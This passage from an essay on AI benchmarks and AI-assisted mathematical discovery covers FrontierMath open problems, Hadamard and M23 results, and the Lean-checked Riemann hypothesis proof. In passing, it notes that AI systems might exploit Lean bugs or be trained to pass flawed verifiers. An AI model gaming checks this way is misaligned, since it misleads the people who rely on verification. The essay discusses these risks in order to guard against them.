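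Under the earlier definitions of "new", these answers were absent from the published record as far as the organizers knew, but at least one person already had them. Chandra and colleagues call the work "turn-the-crank" research, meaning that it extends existing results with known techniques. They think some of the answers would be publishable but none would be a breakthrough. They had advised contributors to publish anything important themselves, so the set could not have contained a major open problem.

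### Four ways out

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham describes four properties of the classic benchmark: it consists only of text, its tasks take an expert no more than several hours, its answers are easy to mark, and human experts do better on it than AI. Burnham thinks this combination is obsolete and that a useful new benchmark has to give up at least one of the four. Each choice has a different benefit, but all of them take more time and money than the classic design.

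The easiest option is to move beyond text. Burnham's colleagues bought a piece of IKEA furniture, labeled the parts, and asked AI systems which step of the manual first uses each part. The best models scored around 40%, while people seemed able to finish in well under half an hour. One person can make a test like this in a week and grade it with an ordinary answer key.

Longer tasks would show whether a system can maintain a coherent plan and learn as it goes. Burnham suggests long runs of a card game such as Magic: The Gathering, since people get good at games by playing them repeatedly. Another possibility is a very large programming job, such as writing a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) as good as those programmers commonly use. He is less sure how long software tasks with precise specifications will stay hard, because a system can keep testing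 its own work until it passes.

Examiners can test work that has no short answer, such as a proof, an article or a legal argument, if they accept that it will be harder to mark. Burnham advises using people who already judge such work for a living. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, the official judges marked AI proofs by the same criteria as the students'. Burnham would like to see whether an AI system can win a best-paper award at a conference or publish an article in a law review.

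The remaining choice is to set tasks that no person can yet do. Some of these are still easy to mark. For example, a program can check answers to the unsolved problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems. In other tasks, the goal is to get the best result possible, such as the fastest version of a numerical program. A benchmark of that kind remains useful after AI passes the human record, because systems can keep improving.

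This is the only one of the four changes that requires a system to go beyond what people already know. The furniture test has an answer key, so a perfect score would be no more evidence of discovery than a perfect score on GPQA. A compiler would be hard to write, but good compilers already exist. Burnham's proposals aim to keep benchmarks informative, which is a broader goal than testing for new knowledge.

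### Easy questions that still catch the best models

An exam can be informative without being difficult for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter in each word.

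The exam has 136 families of four questions, each made up of an original and three variations. At least one of five models had to answer each original incorrectly at least once in four attempts, and the mistake had to look absurd to a person. The exam therefore collects known weak spots and does not estimate how often AI fails on everyday questions.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly when tested once on each, which is saturation by the usual measure. Kelly and colleagues then measured how often a model was right on every repeated attempt at every variation in a family of questions. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

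Some of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. But this also affects people who use the system for real work, and a score from single attempts doesn't show it.

Burnham doubts that slips on easy questions matter much in practice. He compares them to human cognitive biases, finds them increasingly hard to elicit, and suspects that a system would usually catch its own mistake during a larger task. He may well be right about trick questions in text, but his view is less convincing for images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A system that misreads an image and then reasons carefully from the misreading will probably not notice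 the error.

On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.7% per attempt but solved 91.4% of the questions at least once in four tries. Which figure matters depends on whether someone can tell the correct attempts from the wrong ones. A system this inconsistent could still make discoveries where a proof checker can reject its failures. The same system could be a poor choice for reading laboratory images, where a wrong answer might look just like a right one.

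### What saturation shows

In the podcast, Burnham concluded only that a system that saturates a benchmark without cheating can do tasks like the ones on it. A system that saturates GPQA can answer self-contained, graduate-level science questions, which is already a great deal. His colleague Tom Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve such questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than those that followed when models got half of them right.

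An exam differs from research partly because the examiner has already chosen a question worth asking, made it precise, and established that it has an answer within reach. Chandra and colleagues point out that in physics a concrete calculation with a checkable answer comes late in the process, after people have built a theory and worked out what to ask of it. Knowing that an answer exists also helps. When Astra worked without the web, it rejected two of the 50 problems as impossible to solve. That response is bound to be wrong on an exam, where every problem has an answer, but in research it might be right, and the researcher would have to find out.

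*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025) argued that problems with numerical answers usually require different skills from writing proofs or working as a mathematician. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical physics, argues that research-level difficulty doesn't by itself test whether a system can extend a theory. It therefore separates 63 problems that require deriving published results from 43 that require working out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. Even the second group has reference derivations, so the examiners still know where a good answer should lead.

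Exam scores can still be relevant to discovery. Before the recent results in mathematics, Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In mathematics the gap was short. AI's score on FrontierMath reached 94% in the same year that AI began to solve open problems in large numbers. Someone who had taken the rising scores as an early sign of discovery would have predicted this better than most forecasters.

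The same inference has worked less well in physics. Exam scores there are now almost as high, but as of October 2026 Chandra and colleagues knew of no notable breakthrough by an autonomous agent. Based on experience they say they can't quantify, they think current agents are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is still interesting. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to the kind of agent that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agent was built on the same family of models that had just done so well on the group's corrected exams. It fully solved none of the problems and made considerably less progress than such agents had made in mathematics. Several problems are too few to establish what AI can't do in physics, but they do show that a model can do very well on the exams and still get stuck on open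 problems.

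## Unsolved problems whose answers a program can check

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a list of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can check whether a proposed solution is correct. Unlike the FrontierMath exam, it has no answer key. Epoch AI released a pilot version with 14 problems on January 27, 2026, and by July 31 the list had grown to 50.

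By then AI had already settled some well-known open problems. Those results show that AI can sometimes settle such problems, but not how often, because nobody knows how many others the same systems failed on. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) presents the list of unsolved problems as a kind of denominator for AI's contributions to mathematics. Mathematicians chose the problems beforehand, so the ones AI fails to solve are counted too.

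### How a problem gets onto the list

Working mathematicians propose the problems, usually from their own research. They also estimate how many people have seriously tried each one and how long the best-suited mathematician would need for a 50% chance of solving it. In the pilot, the time estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Contributors warned Epoch AI that such guesses might be no better than noise.

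An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, then judges whether a problem matters enough. Epoch AI sorts the accepted problems into four tiers:

| Tier | What it means |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | Someone posed the problem at least 10 years ago and at least two independent teams have worked on it, but no large research program depends on it. |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher would be happy to produce work of this caliber regularly, but few people outside the subfield would pay attention. |
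| Major Advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution. |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it might be one of the year's best results. |

When a problem seemed to fit more than one tier, Epoch AI usually chose the lower one to avoid downgrading the problem after someone solved it.

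Every problem also has its own verifier. Some are very simple. If a problem asks for whole numbers that satisfy an equation, the verifier plugs them in and checks that the two sides match. Other problems ask for a construction that works for every positive integer, and no program can try them all. For these, the AI system submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on large integers for which nobody has a construction and a blind search would take far too long. An algorithm that passes very probably works in general, but the test doesn't prove it.

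A verifier is hard to test when no correct solution exists to try it on. Epoch AI therefore uses variants of the problem that people have already solved, and has both people and AI models review the code. The variants also serve as warm-up questions for the AI systems being tested. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the warm-ups, so they could follow the instructions and work in the subject. They showed little promise on the unsolved problems, and sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it.

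Under the settings Epoch AI published in July, a model gets four attempts at each problem. In each attempt it can write up to a million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), run code and search the web. A model can easily fail all four attempts at a problem it is able to solve. If it solves the problem one time in five, this will happen about 41% of the time.

When a verifier accepts a solution, Epoch AI notes it on the problem's page, but it adds the problem to the total only after a mathematician confirms the result. It then retires the problem, because later systems could look up the published solution. Because solved problems are retired, Epoch AI doesn't report percentage scores. If the first system solved the three easiest problems, the next would be tested on the 47 harder ones and would score lower partly because it was tested later.

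### A matrix with 668 rows

One of the problems asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which every pair of rows is orthogonal. That means that if you multiply two rows entry by entry and add up the products, you get zero. Here is one of order 4:

```
 1   1   1   1
 1  −1   1  −1
 1   1  −1  −1
 1  −1  −1   1
```

The first two rows give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the other five pairs also give 0. A matrix of order 668 has 668 × 667 / 2 = 222,778 pairs of rows. Checking them all takes about 149 million multiplications, which a laptop can do quickly.

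The order must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. With three or more rows, we can flip the signs of whole columns until the first row contains only 1s, without affecting whether any two rows are orthogonal. The second and third rows must then each be half 1s and half −1s, and they must agree in exactly half of the columns. These conditions hold only if the four possible sign pairs in those two rows occur equally often, so the number of columns is divisible by 4.

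Mathematicians conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of 4. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main recipes that produce infinitely many of them. The simplest doubles the size of a matrix by repeating it in three quarters of the new one and reversing its signs in the fourth, as in the example above. Doubling can't produce a matrix of size 668, because 334 isn't a multiple of 4. Two recipes from the English mathematician Raymond Paley would work if 667 or 333 were a power of a prime, but 667 is 23 × 29 and 333 is 9 × 37.

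Before 668, the smallest order with no known Hadamard matrix was 428. IPM's *Hadamard matrix of order 428 found* reports that a cluster of sixteen PCs at the Iranian institute found that matrix after 12 hours. The computers searched for a set of short sequences from which one can build the whole matrix. The same method would produce a matrix of order 668 from sequences of length 56, but as of October 2026 nobody had found suitable ones longer than 46. So 668 remained the smallest open case for about twenty years.

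On August 12, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that he, P. Voinov, Saul Reynolds-Haertle and Claude had found the matrix, along with matrices for the other eleven open orders below 2,000. The announcement consisted of a long string of plus and minus signs and a short program to assemble them. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) describes checking the result on a phone with about 20 lines of Python from an AI coding tool.

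Anyone could confirm the answer within minutes, but the announcement did not include the method used to find it. Nechita considered this omission the most convincing complaint about the announcement, and guessed that the method combined new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing power and software that kept improving candidate answers until one was exact.

Egan and colleagues analyzed the structure of the matrices. The matrix of order 668 has a border four entries wide, and four sequences of 166 signs determine the rest. Each sequence fills a block in which every row is the previous row shifted by one place. This reduces the unknown entries from 446,224 to 664, but there are still about 10<sup>200</sup> ways to choose 664 signs, too many to try one by one. At five of the other orders, the sequences had an unusual regularity, which suggests that the team had searched only among sequences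 of that kind. Egan and colleagues found no sign of such a shortcut at order 668.

When Epoch AI launched the pilot, it warned that a company might solve a problem by running an efficient search on a supercomputer for a month, with less mathematical insight than people expected. Without an account of the method, outsiders cannot tell how far this warning applies to order 668. The success is evidence that people working with Claude can find something specialists had sought for two decades, but it is weaker evidence that Claude had a new mathematical idea.

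But even an unexplained answer can add to knowledge. Egan and colleagues drew a general theorem from their analysis. It covers three of the twelve matrices, and they used it to build matrices of two larger orders. By October they and others had found matrices for 38 more open orders below 10,000, several with constructions like those in the announcement. The smallest open order is now 2,396. Egan's group relied heavily on Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote the programs for much of the work.

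### M23 and the question of credit

Another problem on the list, which Epoch AI rated a Major Advance, is to find a polynomial whose Galois group is the Mathieu group M23. A polynomial's Galois group consists of the rearrangements of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them that uses only rational numbers. The roots of x² − 2 are √2 and −√2, and swapping them preserves every such relation, so the group consists of the swap and the rearrangement that leaves both roots in place. A typical polynomial of degree 23 allows all of the roughly 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> rearrangements of its 23 roots, but the solution must allow only the 10,200,960 in M23.

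M23 is one of the 26 sporadic groups, the finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Mathematicians had found suitable polynomials for the other 25, nearly all in the 1980s. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* gave a 95–99% chance that the M23 problem was solvable as stated, and a guess of 3 to 12 months for an expert to solve it. As a warm-up, systems had to find a polynomial for the related group M22, for which such constructions are well known.

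Six mathematicians solved the M23 problem in about ten weeks. *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of their work to a workshop on AI and number theory in late May. They reduced the problem to seven candidate curves and computed the curves numerically. They had reason to expect that none of the seven would lead to a polynomial with rational coefficients, but one did, and they have no conceptual explanation for it. The problem allowed coefficients of up to 99 digits, but those of the first polynomial in their paper have at most 14.

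Huang and colleagues used two Claude models and ChatGPT to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out other approaches and devise computational strategies. They wrote the paper without AI and checked the final results with conventional algebra software. One of the mathematicians said that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear". Another said that people had clearly made some of the most important decisions.

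At the time, Epoch AI credited AI with a solution only if AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and it relied heavily on the solvers' own accounts to decide. It therefore marked M23 as solved by humans on August 11. The next day it provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, even though three people had worked on that too. The M23 group had described its collaboration in some detail, while the Hadamard team had said very little. Relying on these accounts can give AI more credit when people disclose less.

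On September 16, Epoch AI changed the rule by adding a label, "human + AI", for problems that probably wouldn't have been solved without AI but that AI didn't solve on its own. It applied the label to several problems that already had solutions. *A computational framework for multidimensional loop-cocyclic Hadamard matrices* (2026), a mathematics paper that cites the Hadamard page, describes the problem's status in September as provisionally solved by AI and humans together. Epoch AI suggests that anyone who needs a simple split between humans and AI should count such cases as AI solutions. That is reasonable for measuring what AI makes possible, but it would exaggerate what AI can do alone.

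### Problems that Epoch AI had to remove

Epoch AI's public log of changes to the benchmark shows several ways such a test can go wrong. For example, a verifier may reject a correct solution. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers wouldn't have recognized correct solutions reliably enough. One asked for a surface with a large number of singularities, which are points where the surface isn't smooth. The other asked for an algorithm to decide whether a knot has unknotting number one, which means that passing the string through itself once can undo the knot. A correct algorithm might, for example, be too slow to finish on the test knots. The knot problem had been the pilot's example of a Breakthrough.

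Wrongly rejecting a solution is probably a more serious risk here than wrongly accepting one. Mathematicians look at every solution the verifier accepts, so they have a good chance of noticing a false success. But a correct solution that the verifier rejects looks like thousands of other failures, so people have little reason to read it.

Other problems turned out to be too minor. In March, Epoch AI removed one that already had an AI-generated solution, because it decided that no solution would be publishable on its own. In July it removed another, about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points), because in hindsight the problem wasn't notable enough to include.

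These corrections may well have been right. In the editors' commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom points out that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty until somebody found a surprisingly elegant and simple proof. But if people reconsider a problem's importance mainly after AI has solved it, they will lower the ratings of the problems AI solves and leave the unsolved ones unchanged. It would be fairer to review the whole list on a fixed schedule, including the unsolved problems.

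Epoch AI removed another problem for a third reason. The task was to find a counterexample to a conjecture about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, which are numbers that arise in algebra and combinatorics. Epoch AI lost confidence that any counterexample would be small enough for the verifier to check, so a system could have failed for a reason unrelated to its ability.

Epoch AI has also stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website, though it still reports solutions and notable partial progress. Readers can see which problems remain unsolved but not how each model's attempts went wrong, which makes the list less useful for calculating how often models succeed.

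### Constructions, impossible problems and OpenAI

A program can check a matrix, a polynomial or a counterexample much more easily than an argument that no such object exists. The benchmark is therefore biased toward constructions, and its problems come disproportionately from combinatorics and number theory. Romik gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. A disproof would be the kind of result the benchmark can verify, but a proof would not.

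Epoch AI accepts this criticism and adds that AI may be especially good at problems whose answers a program can check. It argues that the problems are still real, so solving one is progress in mathematics even if we learn little from it about other areas. I find this convincing for individual solutions, but it doesn't make the list a fair sample of mathematics.

Some of the problems probably have no solution. If the object a problem asks for doesn't exist, no system can pass the verifier. Epoch AI combined rough guesses about each problem to estimate that the unsolvable share is very likely at least 10% and probably below 40%. Perhaps 30 to 45 of the 50 problems can therefore be solved, so a system that had solved 30 might have 15 solvable problems left, or none. Litt concludes that nobody will ever know when the benchmark is saturated.

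Epoch AI included some problems that may have no solution, because accepting only those that almost certainly have one would have excluded some of the most important. It allowed problems on which experts had no clear view, but left out those that mathematicians generally believe have no solution, such as finding an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. One of the included problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous question about whether an unusual kind of four-dimensional sphere exists. If an ordinary mathematical proof shows that a problem has no solution, Epoch AI will credit AI when the proof was mainly AI's work and otherwise remove the problem.

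Epoch AI thinks failures can still be informative when they cover a whole tier. Suppose each of ten problems has an independent 40% chance of being unsolvable. The chance that all ten are unsolvable is about 1 in 10,000, so a system that fails on every one has almost certainly missed a solution it could have found. Independence is doubtful, since the hardest problems may be unsolvable for similar reasons, but only a very strong connection between them could explain away a complete failure.

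Epoch AI sells access to its verifiers, and so far OpenAI is the only buyer. A company with a verifier can check as many attempts as it likes in private, and it could also train a model to pass the program's checks, including any that are mistaken. This is less worrying than OpenAI's access to most of the solutions for the original FrontierMath, because a verifier contains no answers.

Epoch AI replies that anyone can buy access on the same terms and that the money pays for new problems, which take mathematicians a lot of work. Unlike with the original FrontierMath, Epoch AI owns all of the problems. Buyers must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem about any success. They apparently don't have to report failures, so OpenAI could announce a solution without outsiders knowing how many attempts it took. Access hardly matters for the simplest problems because people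 can write their own verifiers, and Anthropic's researchers solved the Hadamard problem without buying one.

### What has been solved

AI's first success was on a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019. Brian had since tried several times to prove it and failed. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. In Epoch AI's own later tests, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all solved the problem at least some of the time. Brian had rated the problem "Moderately Interesting" and planned to publish the result.

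A Solid Result followed in July on a problem about the 2-adic absolute Galois group, an object from number theory. This problem required more than passing the verifier. According to High Learning Rate's *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (2026), Epoch AI marked it as solved after the mathematicians David Roe and David Turturean turned the models' output into a full proof.

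Epoch AI counted three AI solutions on July 31. M23 and the Hadamard matrix brought the total to at least five by mid-September, counting problems that people and AI solved together. There are now solutions involving AI in each of the three lower tiers, but the only known one in the Major Advance tier, M23, depended heavily on human judgment.

### The same test with proofs

Lean would let examiners include problems that require a proof. Epoch AI decided against using it for this list, partly because some problems are hard to state in Lean. It also wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to translate an argument into code, and it worried that AI systems might exploit obscure bugs in Lean, a programming language that is still maturing.

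Translating a proof into Lean so that a program can check it can be an enormous job. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

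A month after expanding the first list, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, which does use Lean. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the roughly 650 Erdős problems that were still open, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. A system can submit either a proof or a disproof, which avoids most of the difficulty with impossible problems. If a conjecture is false, the system can show that it is false. (A statement could still be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms.)

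This benchmark does give percentage scores, because Epoch AI keeps solved problems on the list and cuts the models off from the internet. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. In the first round, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models solved none.

Those scores depend on the budget and on luck. In further attempts with more money and different setups, Astra solved three more conjectures, two of them in only one of three tries. Successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Including failed attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 to get five solutions, or about $44,000 each. A company that reported only the cost of its successful attempts would make such discoveries look far cheaper than they are.

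The score is out of 68, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts only 65 separate problems. One is to find how many colors are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. It appears as three conjectures, one for each possible answer. Proving any one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could settle all three and raise a score by more than four percentage points.

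By October 29, less than two months after the benchmark's release, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs, which the company produced outside the benchmark's limits on time and money.

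## Open problems that AI has solved, and how many it tried

AI's solutions to famous open problems show that it can solve some of them, but not how often it succeeds. Epoch AI calls these solutions an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Estimating a success rate also requires counting the failures, just as doctors who want to know how often a drug causes a rare reaction have to count the patients who took it and stayed well. But developers have seldom disclosed their failures, and they mostly chose the problems themselves.

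### From one conjecture to several hundred results

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946. He thought that the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart can grow only very slightly faster than the number of points. The disproof shows it can grow distinctly faster.

On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more results, from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* lists some of them. One tightens a limit, unchanged since 1978, on how densely spheres can fill a space with many dimensions. Another disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that mathematicians can recover certain groups from the infinite-dimensional algebras built from them.

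OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, but it was unclear whether it meant for all ten or for each. Willison (2026) took it to mean each, and remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. The problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth.

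The same internal model then produced a much larger batch, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 problems. Two analyses give a sense of what they contain: Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of the results in computer science, combinatorics and some related fields. Among the results are these:

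- A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how closely a fast program can approximate the best solution to a problem. One consequence concerns splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The proof implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard, so a fast program for it would yield fast programs for thousands of other problems that computer scientists think have none.
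- A proof that L = BPL, which means that a program with very little memory gains no essential power from tossing coins.
- An answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions.
- A proof that five colors are not enough in the plane-coloring problem from FrontierMath Erdős, so the answer must be six or seven.

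On October 26 OpenAI added a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It published the proof alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. This conjecture says, roughly, that a set containing a needle pointing in every direction can't be too thin. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

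Few of the October 6 results are objects that the verifiers in the last section could check. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21%. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement, so a reader needs either a Lean proof or a lot of time to check the argument.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, zeta is the infinite sum 1/1<sup>s</sup> + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + .... Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number. The hypothesis is that all of its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

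These zeros limit how irregularly the primes can be spread out. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> primes below 10<sup>24</sup>. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that zeta has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, so the best standard estimate of that count is off by at most about 10<sup>21</sup>. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, that limit falls to about 10<sup>12</sup>. Both limits ignore smaller factors. Leech and colleagues point out that, before October, nobody had excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width in the region where they might lie.

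On November 20, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the whole hypothesis, found with Claude. Alpöge is a number theorist who also worked on the Hadamard matrices, and he had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He says he had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simpler setting and guided Claude to a part of number theory where the same combination might work.

Claude then contributed many of the decisive steps. One involves theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X theta lifts to study the primes up to X, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

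An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps. The first, which contains nearly all of the difficulty, proves that certain sums over the primes cannot rise far above their expected value, at least throughout some very long ranges of numbers. The second shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would affect those sums more than this limit allows, so no such zero exists. The third uses the fact that the zeros that matter come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line where the real part is 1/2. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left of it either.

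Alpöge posted his claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as Lean code, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. He did not release a paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to his explanation in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, so it might have been a long time before anyone read a written version of that length.

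Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the Lean files on the day of the announcement. He also listed the axioms on which the theorems depend and found only the three standard ones that most Lean proofs use. Any step assumed without proof would have shown up in that list.

Lean itself could still contain a bug. A fairly small program called the kernel makes Lean's final check of each step, and other people have written their own versions of it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these versions accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. Two older checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one of the definitions, not because they found a mistake.

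Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate set of checks and finished the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports no errors in the compilation, the axioms, a replay of every file through Lean's kernel, or a check of nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems by an independent kernel. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had found the proof. This is less of a concern because dozens of people reported compiling the code and getting the same exported file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities, whose volunteers maintain Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof on November 21.

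Compiling a Lean file runs code, so a malicious file could in principle tamper with the program that checks it. The final checks avoided this risk by running on the export, a plain list of the proof's steps (about 62 gigabytes) that can't run code. Two of the checkers also have formal proofs that, if ordinary set theory is sound, they can't accept a false theorem.

Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument drastically, probably immediately. On November 25, five days after the announcement, a version appeared with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein checked it too, and it passed.

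A shorter proof can still be hard to understand. Rubinstein has also been writing a readable account with the help of several AI models. The second draft, dated November 22, was 265 pages long and reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking statements. It doesn't fully prove any of them. The Lean code does prove the hypothesis, so the gaps are in the draft's explanation.

On the same day, by chance, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

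### Whether the code states the right theorem

After Lean accepts a proof, people still have to judge whether the code states the theorem they had in mind. Leaving out a condition can make a hard conjecture easy to refute, and adding one can make it easy to prove.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people could start from a statement that Alpöge had not written, because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained one. Specialists in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. In words, the statement is that every complex number s at which zeta equals zero, other than 1 and the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2.

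Without the exception for negative even numbers, anyone could refute the statement by pointing to −2. FrontierMath Erdős accepts disproofs, so a slip like this could earn a system a point there. The statement also excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib had to assign one. The fraction 1/2 would equal 0 in Lean if the 1 and the 2 were natural numbers, because whole-number division rounds down. Here the statement compares the fraction with a real number, so Lean treats it as one half.

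The next step was to confirm that Alpöge's code proved this statement and not a different one with the same name. A library of 17 million lines could change the meaning of a symbol somewhere, by accident or on purpose, and nobody will read it all. So the Lean community put the statement in a small separate file that relies only on Mathlib, which left people just a few lines to judge. Two independent programs then compared that file with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library and found an exact match.

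The generalized hypothesis took more human judgment because Mathlib did not supply the statements, so the release contains its own. The hypothesis is a similar claim about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the release's statements clause by clause. Some Dirichlet L-functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0, and the release excludes these by requiring the real part to be strictly greater than 0. With "at least 0" instead, the statement would have been false. The name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" also refers to claims about larger families of functions, which this proof does not cover.

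OpenAI's October results had not gone through the same process when Leech and colleagues wrote about them on October 10, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch probably varies a lot between results. The formal statement about zeta's zeros and the 7/8 limit is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of zeta, which leaves little room for a mistake. A problem about objects that Mathlib doesn't contain requires new definitions, any of which could be wrong.

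Statements that AI has translated into Lean may contain errors. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but its work was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. AI systems got much better at formalizing mathematics over the summer. In September experts accepted Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took a group of agents 11 days. By November, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours.

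### 372 out of about 4,000

According to OpenAI's repository, the company gave its model about 4,000 problems during the evaluation. This figure makes the October release unusually informative because it allows a rough estimate of the success rate, though the estimate depends on what counts as a success. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The remaining 10% presumably involve other kinds of progress, such as a better bound.

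| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The 3.9% is the share of problems for which readers don't have to trust a written argument, provided that the formal statements are right. It is not a better estimate of the model's ability than the 5.9%, because some of the results with Lean proofs may cover only special cases, and many of those without one are probably correct. Counting papers instead of problems would be worse than any of these choices, because with 722 papers on 372 problems, the model would appear to have achieved almost twice as much.

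Even a 5.9% success rate is remarkable for problems that specialists had left open. Leech and colleagues contrast the release with an earlier OpenAI announcement, in which the success rate was 45%. The two rates come from different sets of problems, so the lower one does not mean that the model had become worse.

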